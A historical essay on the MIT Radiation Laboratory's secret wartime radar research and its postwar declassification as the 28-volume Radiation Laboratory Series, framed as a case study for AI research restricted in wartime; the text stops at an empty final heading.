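# The MIT Radiation Laboratory, the postwar release of wartime electronics research, and what it implies for AI research closed by a war

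## Radar research in secret, 1940–1945

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), usually called the Rad Lab, was the largest American centre for microwave radar research during the Second World War. Its staff worked in secret from late 1940 until the end of 1945. After the war the US government cleared much of what they had learned for release, and McGraw-Hill published it between 1947 and 1953 as the 28-volume MIT Radiation Laboratory Series (the Series).

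When a war restricts a field's research results to authorized people, does the world lose the progress it would have made, or only get it later? The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a government at war could close much of that research too. Radar is a good case to start with, since the people involved left a long record of both the secret work and its release.

Secrecy could slow progress for both outsiders and insiders. Outsiders cannot build on results they cannot read, and some results may never be released. Insiders may also slow down if the rules that keep information from an enemy also keep it from colleagues in the next building. The war years mostly show how fast insiders could work while the field was closed.

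### How radar works, and why wavelength mattered

Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A transmitter sends a short pulse of radio energy, a little of it bounces off a ship or aircraft, and a receiver picks up what comes back. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the pulse covers the distance twice. The range is therefore R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo that arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse comes from an object 15 kilometres away.

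American pulse radar began at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981) describes the first test on an aircraft, in December 1934. Robert Page, a research engineer, watched a dot sweep out a circle on an oscilloscope screen while a small plane flew up and down the Potomac. The dot was supposed to jump once when the transmitter fired and again when an echo came in, and the gap between the two bumps would give the range. The system barely worked, because the bumps ran together and the plane had to fly so close that a person could have found it more easily by eye or ear. Page was disappointed for a couple of days, but the result convinced his supervisors to continue the project.

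These early sets used long waves. The Navy's 1936 model ran at 28.6 megahertz (a wavelength of about 10 metres) and needed an antenna nearly 250 feet long, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2015), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The engineers then moved to 200 megahertz (1.5 metres), which they thought was the highest frequency existing vacuum tubes could handle. In trials at sea in January 1939, the new set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away. Carriers and battleships had room for such equipment, but aircraft and small escort ships did not.

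A dish of diameter D concentrates waves of wavelength λ into a beam roughly λ/D radians wide. Suppose the nose of a night fighter has room for a dish 75 centimetres across. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the beam is 10/75, or 0.13 radians, wide, which is about 8 degrees. At 1.5 metres, the formula gives 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, but it breaks down at that width because the dish hardly aims the waves at all. To get an 8-degree beam at 1.5 metres, the fighter would need a dish about 11 metres across, roughly the wingspan of a Spitfire.

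A wide beam blurred a target's direction, but a worse problem was that from an aircraft it also struck the ground, which returned a far stronger echo than another plane did. The nearest ground was straight below, so ground echoes hid any target farther away than the fighter's own height. A crew at 3,000 metres could not pick out a bomber more than about 3 kilometres ahead. With microwaves, which are radio waves from about 30 centimetres down to millimetres in length, designers could point a narrow beam forward and keep most of it off the ground.

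Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood these advantages before the war but lacked a tube with enough power. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. A set's maximum range therefore grows only with the fourth root of its power. The best American microwave tube, the klystron, gave about one watt at 10 centimetres, far too little for a useful radar.

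In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a tube that produced kilowatts of power. Their cavity magnetron was a block of copper with a round hole through the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening off it. A heated cathode in the central hole gave off electrons, and a magnet bent their paths so that they circled the hole. As the electrons passed the mouths of the cavities, they set up electrical oscillations, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size of the cavities fixed the wavelength. A thousandfold increase in power multiplies a radar's range by about 5.6, the fourth root of a thousand. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the British put the device to use before they really understood how it worked.

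### From the Tizard mission to the Rad Lab

In July 1940, a month after the fall of France, the British government proposed an exchange of technical secrets with the still-neutral United States. A mission under Henry Tizard, the chemist who had guided Britain's air defence research, reached Washington by early September and brought a cavity magnetron. The two sides soon found that prewar secrecy had led them to duplicate each other's work. One type of British coastal radar and the US Navy's newest shipboard set ran at the same frequency and shared their main features, although neither group of designers had known about the other.

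The Americans had just set up an agency that could make use of the magnetron. On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took President Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee of civilian scientists to research weapons, and Roosevelt approved it on the spot. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how this National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) contracted its research out to universities and firms instead of running its own laboratories. That was a radical step when the federal government paid for little outside research except in agriculture. In June 1941 Roosevelt put the committee under a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led and Congress funded. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third, and total spending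 passed $536 million by the middle of 1946.

Much of what is known about the Rad Lab's beginnings comes from its founders. *Index* (Henney, 1953), the last volume of the Series, printed recollections by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and Lee DuBridge, the physicist who directed the laboratory. Compton was responsible for detection devices on the NDRC, and he assigned the subject to Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist who had a private laboratory north of New York. In 1940 the two men toured Army and Navy establishments, where they saw radar in operation for the first time. The services were busy with longer waves, so Loomis chose microwaves. Compton recalled that at the Army's manoeuvres that autumn, the rules kept even generals away from the radar sets unless their duties directly involved the equipment.

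Then Tizard's party revealed the magnetron. (Compton credited it to Mark Oliphant, who headed the Birmingham department where Randall and Boot worked.) E. G. Bowen, a British physicist who had developed radar for aircraft, came with the mission, and he and Loomis settled on a first project, a 10-centimetre radar set that night fighters could use to find bombers. They needed a laboratory near both an airfield and the sea. The founders first tried a Carnegie Institution building in Washington, which had too little space, and then an Army hangar at Bolling Field, which the Army withdrew just before the committee was to vote on it. MIT was the third choice. Compton thought this was lucky, because neither Washington site could have held the laboratory at its later size.

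The founders chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" as cover because it suggested nuclear physics, which Ernest Lawrence studied at a laboratory of the same name in Berkeley. Recruits signed secrecy agreements before learning what the work was. DuBridge dated the laboratory from 10 November 1940, when about 15 physicists met at MIT, but other accounts date it from late October, when the NDRC approved the contract. Most of the 15 had never heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio. But many of the early recruits had worked with cyclotrons, which accelerate atomic particles. Like a radar, a cyclotron has circuits that pulse large amounts of high-frequency power.

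By the middle of January 1941, the laboratory's scientists had a crude radar running in a shack on a roof at MIT. By March they were flying one in a bomber, and in May they turned a model over to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had an Army order to develop and produce it. The laboratory nearly collapsed that spring over staffing and money. The scientists' home universities had lent them for one year and wanted to know whether they were coming back, but Congress did not vote the next year's money until the end of June. MIT's executive committee pledged half a million dollars towards salaries, about half of what the laboratory needed, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. agreed to underwrite the rest.

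The laboratory had over 400 staff by the attack on Pearl Harbor and just under 4,000 at the end of the war, of whom about 1,200 were scientists and engineers. DuBridge counted about 100 models of radar that the laboratory had developed in whole or in part. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the figure at 150 systems, and the difference may depend on what counts as a separate model. By the end of the war, manufacturers had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that began at the Rad Lab. The night-fighter set mattered less than the radars developed from it, which found submarines, aimed guns and guided bombers through cloud.

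DuBridge stressed that research in the strict sense made up only a small part of the laboratory's work. A research division under Isidor Rabi, a physicist from Columbia University, looked for new effects and tried to understand known ones. The two largest divisions developed components such as magnetrons, antennas and receivers, and several others combined the components into complete sets for aircraft, ships and ground stations. Staff members also ran trials in combat, trained mechanics, helped factories with their designs and built small batches of new equipment by hand. So a large share of what they learned was how to make devices work reliably, which is harder to put in a journal article than a new effect is.

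Compton and DuBridge were both writing about the great success of their careers, in a volume that celebrated it. Gross and Sampat advise caution with such first-hand accounts of OSRD because the writers often had views to promote about how government should support science. The dates and staff numbers agree well with other records, but the judgements about why the laboratory succeeded need more care.

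### Who could see the results

Closed research can leave a group without outsiders to catch its mistakes. This happened much less at the Rad Lab than one might expect, because the group of people authorized to share in the work was large. It included the British radar laboratories, scientists from Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the US Army and Navy, and the companies that built the equipment. According to DuBridge's account in Henney, the Rad Lab "borrowed generously" from Bell Laboratories' many contributions on magnetrons, vacuum tubes, receivers and antennas, and also from General Electric, Westinghouse and others.

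Britain and the United States exchanged a large volume of letters and reports. Two British scientists, Bowen and later Denis Robinson, worked at the Rad Lab and kept it in touch with research in Britain. Kenneth Bainbridge, one of the laboratory's first recruits, went to England for an extended visit in 1941, and many others followed. In 1943 the laboratory opened a branch at Malvern, on the grounds of the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the largest British radar laboratory. The Army and the Navy both kept liaison offices at MIT, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day.

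The visits mattered because documents were often not enough. Manufacturers found that a set built to the prototype's physical design might not perform like the prototype, and they had to re-engineer it, often with help from the prototype's makers. Those makers had what historians of technology call tacit knowledge, the skill that people carry from job to job and that documents do not fully convey.

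A trial in June 1941 shows most clearly how the exchange helped both countries. The Rad Lab installed an early model of its night-fighter radar in a Royal Canadian Air Force aircraft and sent it to England with one of its physicists, Dale Corson. The American set had a worse receiver than the British one but a more powerful transmitter. The two teams combined the British receiver with the American transmitter, and the resulting set outperformed both originals. This account comes from DuBridge, and it is more persuasive than his general praise of cooperation because he concedes that his own laboratory's receiver was worse. If either country had kept its design from the other, both would have continued to fly radars with a weaker receiver or transmitter, at least until their own engineers found the fault.

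Work on shorter wavelengths followed a similar pattern. Bell Laboratories copied the first 10-centimetre magnetrons from British designs. Soon after Bell delivered them, the Rad Lab's magnetron group began work with Raytheon's model shop on a 3-centimetre version. They had one operating by the spring of 1941, only about half a year after the Tizard mission landed. For the 75-centimetre dish, going from 10 to 3 centimetres narrows the beam from 8 degrees to a little over 2, and some of the laboratory's best sets used the 3-centimetre wavelength. The next step, to 1 centimetre, would bring the beam under 1 degree, but the problems were severe, and sets were only beginning to enter production when the fighting stopped.

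Columbia University had its own radiation laboratory, which did much of the 1-centimetre work, and its sponsors deliberately kept it apart from the demand for finished equipment at MIT. DuBridge admitted that long-range research at the Rad Lab always struggled against the pressure to deliver radar sets. That pressure came from the war, so a laboratory that published all its results could have felt it just as strongly.

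Even allies did not always know about each other's work. In October 1940 Loomis proposed a long-range radio navigation system, later called Loran, that used the same principle as Gee, a British system. The members of the Tizard mission knew little about Gee, and Loomis seems to have arrived at the idea by himself. Security rules also kept some capable people out of British radar research, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham. They worked on uranium instead, and in February 1940 they discovered that an atomic bomb would need much less of it than physicists had thought.

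Secrecy kept microwave radar from the Germans for about three years. German engineers had explored centimetre waves in the 1930s, but they had no tube powerful enough and too few technical staff, and in January 1939 an official decision directed them to longer waves. In February 1943 a British bomber with a microwave navigation radar came down near Rotterdam. The Germans examined the wreck, finished a report within weeks and had a prototype copy ready for testing within six months. Skilled engineers could evidently learn a great deal from one captured device, once they knew that microwave radar was possible. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the Germans had largely closed the technical gap by late 1944, too late for it to matter.

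### Where secrecy slowed the work

The same study for the Pentagon lists "excessive secrecy" among the things that held radar back, and most of its radar examples come from the losing side. The German navy kept instruction manuals and circuit diagrams off some of its first ships with radar to prevent the documents from being captured, so the crews could not repair their sets. The radar of the *Graf Spee*, the first warship to put to sea with an operational set, failed on 3 October 1939 while the ship was raiding in the South Atlantic. The chief radio mate needed a week to fix it, even after dropping all his other duties. Poor training was also partly to blame.

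A second German case concerned chaff, strips of metal foil that an aircraft drops to fill a radar screen with false echoes. Britain and Germany had both invented it, and commanders in both countries feared that the other side would copy it if they used it. The British held back the foil, which they called Window, from 1942 until July 1943, while they brought in new radars that could detect aircraft through it. The German authorities forbade even research on its properties. When British bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, it blinded German radar for a time. By the end of that year, German engineers had fitted about 1,500 of their sets with devices that helped skilled operators tell foil from aircraft. Since this took only a few months, they could presumably have done much of it before the raid.

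Japan is the most thorough example of secrecy in radar research. Civilian scientists designed radar sets for the navy but could not board the warships that carried them, and nobody told civilian engineers how the equipment performed in combat. Groups worked on single components with little idea of what other groups were making. The army and the navy ran separate programmes, and engineers needed permission to pass information between them. The two services ended up with aircraft-identification systems on different frequencies. In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi, a Japanese professor, invented an antenna that Britain and the United States later adopted for airborne radar. The Japanese military did not learn that the antenna was useful for radar until 1942, from a British set its troops had captured in Singapore.

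Germany and Japan kept secrets from each other as well, and Germany shared far less with Japan than Britain had shared with the United States through Tizard's mission. German officials feared that whatever they gave Japan would end up with the Allies. Even after they relaxed the policy in late 1943, they supplied only what they believed the Allies already knew.

In the United States before 1940, small groups in the Army and the Navy made real advances in radar, but they worked in separate compartments and nobody directed the overall effort. In 1938 the Navy's Bureau of Engineering hired the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to build a rival to the Naval Research Laboratory's set without telling the laboratory. In trials in January 1939, the RCA set could not withstand moisture or gunfire and had difficulty detecting anything beyond 5 miles. The contract could be seen as waste or as a sensible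 hedge that did not work out. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the American lag to compartmentalization, a lack of urgency and the absence of central direction, and does not name secrecy as the cause.

The study selects telling cases from published histories and does not try to measure how many months secrecy delayed anyone. Nearly all the cases also had other causes, which limits what they show about secrecy. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States found necessary for a full radar programme. It was also short of good vacuum tubes, and its high command took little interest in radar until the war in Europe had begun. The German navy hid an excellent air-warning radar from the air force until July 1938. The study classifies that episode as rivalry between services, which seems right, because the navy went on obstructing the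 air force after the secret was out.

Still, the harmful barriers were in similar places. They separated designers from users, one service from another in the same country, or allies from each other. The Rad Lab had few of these barriers. Its engineers went to sea and into combat with their sets, and they often worked out what the services would need before the services asked. None of the study's radar cases concerns research that suffered because physicists at large could not read it. Such harm may have occurred, but it would be very hard to find in a history of the war because there would be no record of a discovery that an outsider failed to make.

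### Rabi's estimate

DuBridge thought that possibly no new technology had ever advanced so fast on so wide a front. According to Robert Buderi's popular history of radar, *The Invention That Changed the World* (1996), Rabi, who led research at both MIT and Columbia, estimated that five years of radar work had equalled about twenty normal years in some fields, while basic science stalled.

Rabi's estimate is one participant's judgement, and nobody can check it directly because the twenty normal years never took place. If it is right, radar advanced at four times the normal pace. But wartime radar differed from a normal field in its budget and staff at least as much as in its secrecy. Before 1940 a few small groups in the United States worked on microwaves, and five years later a single laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people. A field that grows like that will speed up whether or not its results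 are secret, so we cannot infer the effect of secrecy alone from Rabi's ratio. Progress might have been even faster with open publication, though the Germans would have read the results too. The estimate does support the weaker claim that secrecy of the Rad Lab's kind did not prevent very fast progress when combined with money, people and a wide circle of authorized readers.

Physicists from dozens of universities had set aside their own research to build radar, and most of that research went undone for five years. Bush later argued that OSRD's successes had depended on basic knowledge that existed before the war, and Gross and Sampat report that he used this as one of his arguments for government support of basic research in peacetime. If he was right, the Rad Lab was relying on basic science that few people were adding to. Releasing the radar work after the war could not replace the experiments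 that the same physicists would otherwise have done.

In the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe appeared to be near its end, Rabi proposed that the laboratory write up its radar work as a set of books.

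## How the research was cleared for release, 1944–1946

Rabi wanted the books because plans to close the laboratory were already under way, and its scientists, on loan from their universities, would soon leave. According to Buderi, he feared that Bell Laboratories would then be the only place that still held what they had learned. The fear was reasonable, since Bell was a permanent company laboratory and would keep its engineers and files in peacetime. A physicist back at a university would have only his memory, and the secrecy agreement he had signed would stop him from discussing most of it.

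Publishing the books would require officials to declassify the research and somebody to pay the authors after their wartime jobs ended. Louis Ridenour, the physicist who became editor-in-chief of the Series, recalled in Henney that making the formal arrangements was far more troublesome than organizing the writing, mainly because nobody had done anything like it before.

### From Rabi's proposal to a signed contract

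The first outlines, from the autumn of 1944, covered only basic microwave theory and techniques. The planners put them away after German forces attacked through the Ardennes in December and the winter's fighting showed that the war in Europe was not over. Buderi describes staff members angrily confronting Rabi at this point over the effort he was spending on books during a battle.

Work resumed in the late spring of 1945. Ridenour took up his post in May, and his Office of Publications began work around 1 June, a few weeks after Germany surrendered. Progress was slow at first because the war against Japan continued and most of the staff cared more about finishing their technical work than about writing up what they had done. After Japan surrendered in August, the laboratory began to shut down its projects, which freed people to write.

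Buderi and Ridenour disagree about when the manuscripts were finished. Buderi says the work began in late 1944 and most manuscripts were complete when the laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. Ridenour wrote that by the end of 1945 the outlines were mostly finished and the writing was "well under way". Ridenour is the better witness, since he ran the office, and DuBridge also remembered a large staff staying on for six to nine months after the war to write most of the text. If the manuscripts had been finished by December, the laboratory's ordinary budget would have covered nearly all the cost. If Ridenour is right, much of the writing took place after the laboratory closed, so the project needed its own funding.

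It also needed a publisher. Because OSRD was a federal agency, the Government Printing Office had to approve the arrangements, and its officials concluded that a commercial firm would be fastest. Three publishers submitted proposals, and McGraw-Hill's was the most favourable to the government.

Next, somebody had to sign the publishing contract as the author. MIT was the obvious choice because it had run the laboratory under contract, but it would be promising 27 technical volumes from hundreds of individuals, many of whom were about to move away and start new jobs, with only their good faith to rely on. Ridenour thought the negotiations could easily have collapsed over this. He credited two vice-presidents, James Killian of MIT and Curtis Benjamin of McGraw-Hill, with getting the contract signed on 14 November 1945, about six weeks before the laboratory closed.

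OSRD then set aside $500,000 to run the Office of Publications through the first six months of 1946. Buderi gives the project's total cost as $495,024, which suggests that the office kept to its estimate. That was about 0.1 percent of the $536 million that OSRD spent in all.

About 250 of the laboratory's staff stayed to write and edit, according to Buderi. Ridenour planned for about 75 typists at the peak, about 100 draftsmen and a ton and a half of copy paper. No suitable technical style manual existed, so one group wrote one to keep notation and abbreviations consistent across volumes.

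McGraw-Hill paid for typesetting, printing and binding. The royalties went to the US Treasury instead of to the authors, because taxpayers had already paid for the writing. By January 1953 the Treasury had received $132,367, a little over a quarter of what OSRD had set aside. Ridenour thought the royalties might eventually repay the full direct cost of preparing the books. McGraw-Hill estimated that the government had also saved about $260,000 compared with issuing the material as official reports, though as the publisher it had a reason to estimate high.

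The contract limited McGraw-Hill's copyright to ten years for each volume. This followed a general OSRD policy that copyright on a technical monograph should last no longer than was reasonably necessary to secure a first edition. Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, described the policy in his administrative history, *Organizing scientific research for war* (1948). OSRD also bought about 400 copies of each volume and deposited 125 of them with the Library of Congress for exchange with other countries.

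The editors also included work done outside the Rad Lab. B. V. Bowden, from the British Air Commission in Washington, joined the editorial staff, obtained British documents and wrote some of the text himself. The services and most of the important manufacturers had representatives at the laboratory, which helped the editors include work from elsewhere in the United States. Rabi had expected Bell Laboratories to be left with a monopoly, but Mervin Kelly of Bell helped to prevent this by having his staff review manuscripts before publication. They corrected both mistakes and omissions.

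### Two clearances for every volume

Military authorities declassified a great deal of technical material at the end of 1945, but each volume still needed formal security clearance. A special panel of officers and officials from the Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces handled this in two steps. First, the editors went over the draft outlines with the panel, and they either dropped doubtful entries or established that those entries would cover only unclassified material. The same panel then read the finished manuscripts to check that the authors had kept to the agreed content.

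Because the panel reviewed outlines before manuscripts, physicists did not spend months writing chapters on topics that were off limits. The same people judged both, so an author did not have to persuade a new reviewer who knew nothing of the earlier decision. Henney lists eight members of the panel, and Ridenour wrote that they completed a usually troublesome task with very little difficulty.

Ridenour was thanking colleagues, so he may have played down the arguments. He also didn't say how many entries the panel struck out. The books contain only the topics that remained, so it is hard to judge from them how much the panel held back.

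The other clearance concerned patents. The government held patents on many wartime inventions, and reviewers checked that the books did not weaken them, for example by misstating the date or place of an invention. American law at the time gave a patent to whoever could prove the earliest invention, so a wrong date in a book written at government expense could have helped a rival challenge the government's claim. Captain R. A. Lavender, OSRD's principal patent adviser, helped set up the procedure, and John Batchelor did most of the reading.

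Much of the formal clearance came after the Office of Publications had closed. OSRD's liaison office at MIT and its Washington staff had to finish it, so the project depended on the parent agency outlasting the laboratory.

### The wider release

The government had begun planning a general release at about the same time as Rabi. On 17 November 1944 President Roosevelt wrote to Bush asking how the government could make its wartime scientific results known to the world, as far as military security allowed. Roosevelt hoped the results would stimulate new businesses and provide jobs for returning servicemen. Bush gave the question to a committee under Stewart, with Compton of MIT among its members.

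In January 1945, the committee recommended releasing nearly all of the material as soon as the enemy could no longer use it in the war. Its main argument was that scientists in other countries would eventually rediscover everything the Americans knew. The committee concluded that the United States would be safer if it let its own scientists build quickly on each other's results than if it tried to keep possible enemies from catching up.

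British and American researchers duplicated each other's radar work in the 1930s, which gives this argument some support. But delaying a rival can be worthwhile even when rediscovery is certain, as the Allies' lead over Germany in microwave radar had shown. The committee's reasoning is stronger for peacetime, when a few years' lead matters less and losing the exchange of ideas does as much harm as it did during the war.

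The committee was also thinking of students. The armed forces had taken most of the young Americans who would have been studying science, and those who came back would learn the science of 1940 unless the later work reached their teachers.

The government had already tried a more open policy in medicine. During OSRD's first year, the Secretaries of War and the Navy agreed to withhold new medical knowledge only if it promised a military advantage. As a result, OSRD's medical researchers had published several hundred articles by the time the committee reported. Officials could therefore fund a field during a war and still treat secrecy as the exception.

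Bush accepted the committee's view. He admitted that OSRD had made selected groups of scientists work on narrow problems with relatively little information about what other groups were doing. Bush, who had enforced this practice, considered it unavoidable in an emergency, but he thought it had prevented the exchange of ideas that good research needs. The Rad Lab probably suffered less from this than most OSRD projects did, because it shared its work with so many other laboratories. Still, Bush's admission is evidence that secrecy slowed some insiders.

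On 8 June 1945 President Truman signed an order on the release of classified scientific and technical information that the government had produced or paid for. Under *Executive Order 9568* (Truman Library), the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion could review such information and recommend its release. The New York Times (1945) identified the director as Fred Vinson. Before recommending release, Vinson had to discuss each proposal with the agency that had classified the material. If the agency objected, he could take the case to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, whose decision was final. The president could also exclude a whole field from the scheme.

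Truman authorized Vinson to work with the State Department and allied governments so that the allies would follow similar policies. This was especially important for radar, because Britain and the United States shared so much of the knowledge that either could have revealed the other's secrets by publishing first.

A new interdepartmental Publication Board would advise Vinson. Bush had favoured a board split equally between scientists and military men, but Truman chose the Attorney General and the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor, with Vinson as chairman. The Army, the Navy and OSRD could each send a liaison officer. In practice, civilians could propose a release and the military could refuse it. Under the order, a document stayed classified until someone sought its release.

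Truman went further with enemy research than with American research. *Executive Order 9604* (1945), which he signed on 25 August, made "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" the policy for scientific and industrial information taken from enemy countries, although the service secretaries kept the final say. The more generous wording for German research makes sense because American firms stood to gain from German methods, and publishing them revealed nothing about American weapons.

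The Board soon found that finding and copying the documents was a bigger problem than getting permission to release them. In *The Publication Board*, an April 1946 article for librarians, Shaw estimated that the American and captured documents came to tens of thousands of tons. They were scattered over half the world in boxes and caves, often as a single manuscript or a poor microfilm. No catalogue existed, and nobody knew what was there. Microfilming a single lot of 10,000 tons would have taken at least a hundred camera and developing teams more than fifty years.

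The Board therefore usually published a report by listing it and making it available to copy. After it had declassified a report in cooperation with the Army and the Navy, its librarians wrote a short abstract and printed it in a weekly bulletin with the price of a copy. The report itself went to one of a few government libraries, such as the Library of Congress. Anyone could order a microfilm or photostat by paying for the copying. The Board planned to reproduce only 500 to 1,000 reports itself, most of them written by specialist teams that had investigated enemy sites.

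The Board encouraged agencies with spare copies of their own declassified publications to send 130 of each to the Library of Congress, which passed them on to libraries around the country. By mid-December 1945, those libraries had received more than 400 publications this way. Shaw thought much of the remaining material would have little practical use in the near future and that a large part might be worthless. The Board could not sort it all in advance, so it left that to the people who might want to use it.

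The Board's reports from 1945 were varied. *More about United States. Publication Board*, on The Online Books Page, lists a note by a Professor R. Kuhn on a chemical compound and the interrogation of Franz Armand Protzen at a house in north London. A company engineer looking for one useful process would have had to search through many such reports.

OSRD's own reports were somewhat easier to find. In June 1947 the Commerce Department's Office of Technical Services published *OSRD Reports*, an index of those the government had declassified. The Library of Congress's guide *Technical Reports and Standards* describes a microfilm set of 15,000 OSRD reports, chosen as the most important, and 70 bound volumes of summary reports, but some reports in the library's wider collection have never been catalogued.

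Some of these records also took longer to release than the Series. Anyone could buy a volume of the Series by 1953. That year Bush recommended OSRD's summary reports on its research to readers of Henney, but he added that they were available only to authorized persons through official channels.

### Ending the secrecy orders

The Patent Office could also restrict private inventors through secrecy orders, which forbade an applicant to disclose an invention and suspended work on the patent. Congress revived this First World War power on 1 July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War (Gross, 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*).

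Patent examiners sent any application that seemed related to national defence to a special division, where staff from the War Department, the War Production Board, OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War reviewed it. As soon as one of the four agencies recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. The inventor received a standard letter and could not appeal. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent rights and, under a law passed the following year, face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government and seek payment for their use, but only if they eventually received a patent.

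By 14 June 1945 the Army had recorded 11,182 orders. Gross puts the final total at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications filed during the war. The inventions ranged from radar and cryptography to synthetic materials.

Lifting a secrecy order was much harder than issuing one. An agency that wanted to lift one needed the other three to agree, which took two to six months. The orders had no expiry date, and a Navy or Army officer who released the wrong invention might have to answer for it, while hardly anyone would blame him for keeping a harmless one secret. Gross found 4,837 orders in OSRD's records, of which only 311, or about 6 percent, are marked as lifted. The War Production Board was an exception. In 1944 it began reviewing the 1,700 applications for which it had recommended secrecy, and by September 1945 nearly all of those orders had been lifted.

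On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, called the agencies together to speed up the process. The War Department's representatives were worried about inventions they thought should remain secret. As a compromise, they agreed that the agencies would have 90 days to list the applications they wanted to keep secret, and the Patent Office would cancel all the other orders together. This General Rescinding Order took effect on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

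That left about 7 percent of the wartime total. The general order accounts for only part of the drop, because agencies had already lifted some orders one by one and the end of the war had removed the main reason for keeping the rest. But the change in procedure also mattered. An invention had previously stayed secret unless four agencies agreed to free it, whereas now it became free unless an agency asked for an exception by a fixed date. After 30 August, an invention would therefore be released, rather than kept secret, if an official was too busy to look at its file.

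Cancelling a secrecy order let the applicant discuss the invention and try to sell it, but in those years the public could read an application only after the Patent Office had finished examining it and granted the patent. Some applications therefore stayed unpublished well beyond November 1945. Economists have since used these delays to measure the harm caused by secrecy.

Some of the pressure for release came from business. Bush reported that OSRD's contractors were uneasy about secrecy orders because foreign companies might reach world markets before them. National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain because its American secrecy order barred it from going ahead with an application there. At the August meeting, officials who ran the secrecy-order programme worried that a peacetime version would slow technical progress and drive inventors to hide their work. Congress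 created one in 1951, but gave inventors a right of appeal and limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it.

### The conditions that made release possible

Much of the radar research reached outsiders within a few years of the war because several conditions held at the same time.

- The government had paid for the work and could order its release. OSRD did not have to buy the Rad Lab's results from a private owner. It needed help from companies such as Bell Laboratories for some of the material, but those companies had worked under government contracts for years and had reasons to stay on good terms.
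- The authors were still in place. Ridenour recruited them while they were at MIT, among the colleagues who could check their memories. Staying was a sacrifice for many of them, who put off fellowships, professorships or jobs in industry. After the office closed, some finished their chapters in their spare time without pay.
- There was a budget. Henry Guerlac, a historian whom the laboratory had brought in, wrote a long history of its work, but nobody had made similar arrangements to publish it. In 1953 DuBridge was still regretting that there was no way to get it into print.
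- The enemy had lost. Stewart's committee had made release depend on whether the enemy could still use the information in the current war, and after August 1945 the answer was plainly no. If the war had ended in a truce with Germany or Japan still armed, the same test might have kept most of the work secret.
- Release became the default, with exceptions that someone had to list. This was clearest for the patents. The panel for the Series worked in a similar way, since an outline stood unless its members objected to an entry.

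The captured German documents met only some of these conditions. Their owners had lost the war and Truman had made it policy to release them, but the authors were not there to explain their work, and the Publication Board could not afford to copy most of it. In April 1946 an American engineer was legally free to read many of the documents but had little chance of finding the page he needed. The Rad Lab's results could easily have ended up just as hard to use if Ridenour's staff had gone home in September 1945.

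## The Radiation Laboratory Series, 1947–1953

Ridenour's staff stayed, and McGraw-Hill published their first five books in 1947. The last of the 27 technical volumes appeared on 22 March 1951, according to Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951), and the set had more than 16,000 pages, or about 600 a volume. Henney counted 53 authors on the book jackets, and hundreds of other people contributed. The volumes fall roughly into five groups.

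| Subject | Volumes and years of publication |
|---|---|
| Radar and navigation systems | 1 *Radar System Engineering*, 1947; 2 *Radar Aids to Navigation*, 1947; 3 *Radar Beacons*, 1947; 4 *Loran*, 1948 |
| Making, carrying and sending microwaves | 5 *Pulse Generators*, 1948; 6 *Microwave Magnetrons*, 1948; 7 *Klystrons and Microwave Triodes*, 1948; 8 *Principles of Microwave Circuits*, 1948; 9 *Microwave Transmission Circuits*, 1948; 10 *Waveguide Handbook*, 1951; 11 *Technique of Microwave Measurements*, 1947; 12 *Microwave Antenna Theory and Design*, 1949; 13 *Propagation of Short Radio Waves*, 1951; 14 *Microwave Duplexers*, 1948; 26 *Radar Scanners and Radomes*, 1948 |
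| Receivers and signals | 15 *Crystal Rectifiers*, 1948; 16 *Microwave Mixers*, 1948; 22 *Cathode Ray Tube Displays*, 1948; 23 *Microwave Receivers*, 1948; 24 *Threshold Signals*, 1950 |
| General electronic circuits | 17 *Components Handbook*, 1949; 18 *Vacuum Tube Amplifiers*, 1948; 19 *Waveforms*, 1949; 20 *Electronic Time Measurements*, 1949 |
| Control and computing | 21 *Electronic Instruments*, 1948; 25 *Theory of Servomechanisms*, 1947; 27 *Computing Mechanisms and Linkages*, 1948 |

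Fifteen volumes came out in 1948, four in 1949, one in 1950 and two in 1951. Twenty of the 27 were on sale within about three and a half years of Japan's surrender. The delay is longer if counted from the research itself. The Rad Lab had a 3-centimetre magnetron running in the spring of 1941, and *Microwave Magnetrons* appeared seven years later. Some results were published in journals sooner, so the books' dates give an upper limit on the delay.

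The index took until 1953. The last few manuscripts arrived late, and by then the man who was to index them was too busy with other work. Henney took over and decided to leave out the names of all authors, companies and laboratories. Kent Lundberg, who compiled a list of the volumes for MIT, complained half a century later that this made it impossible to look up every mention of Harry Nyquist, whose work at Bell Laboratories underlies much of the volume on control.

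### What a reader could now do

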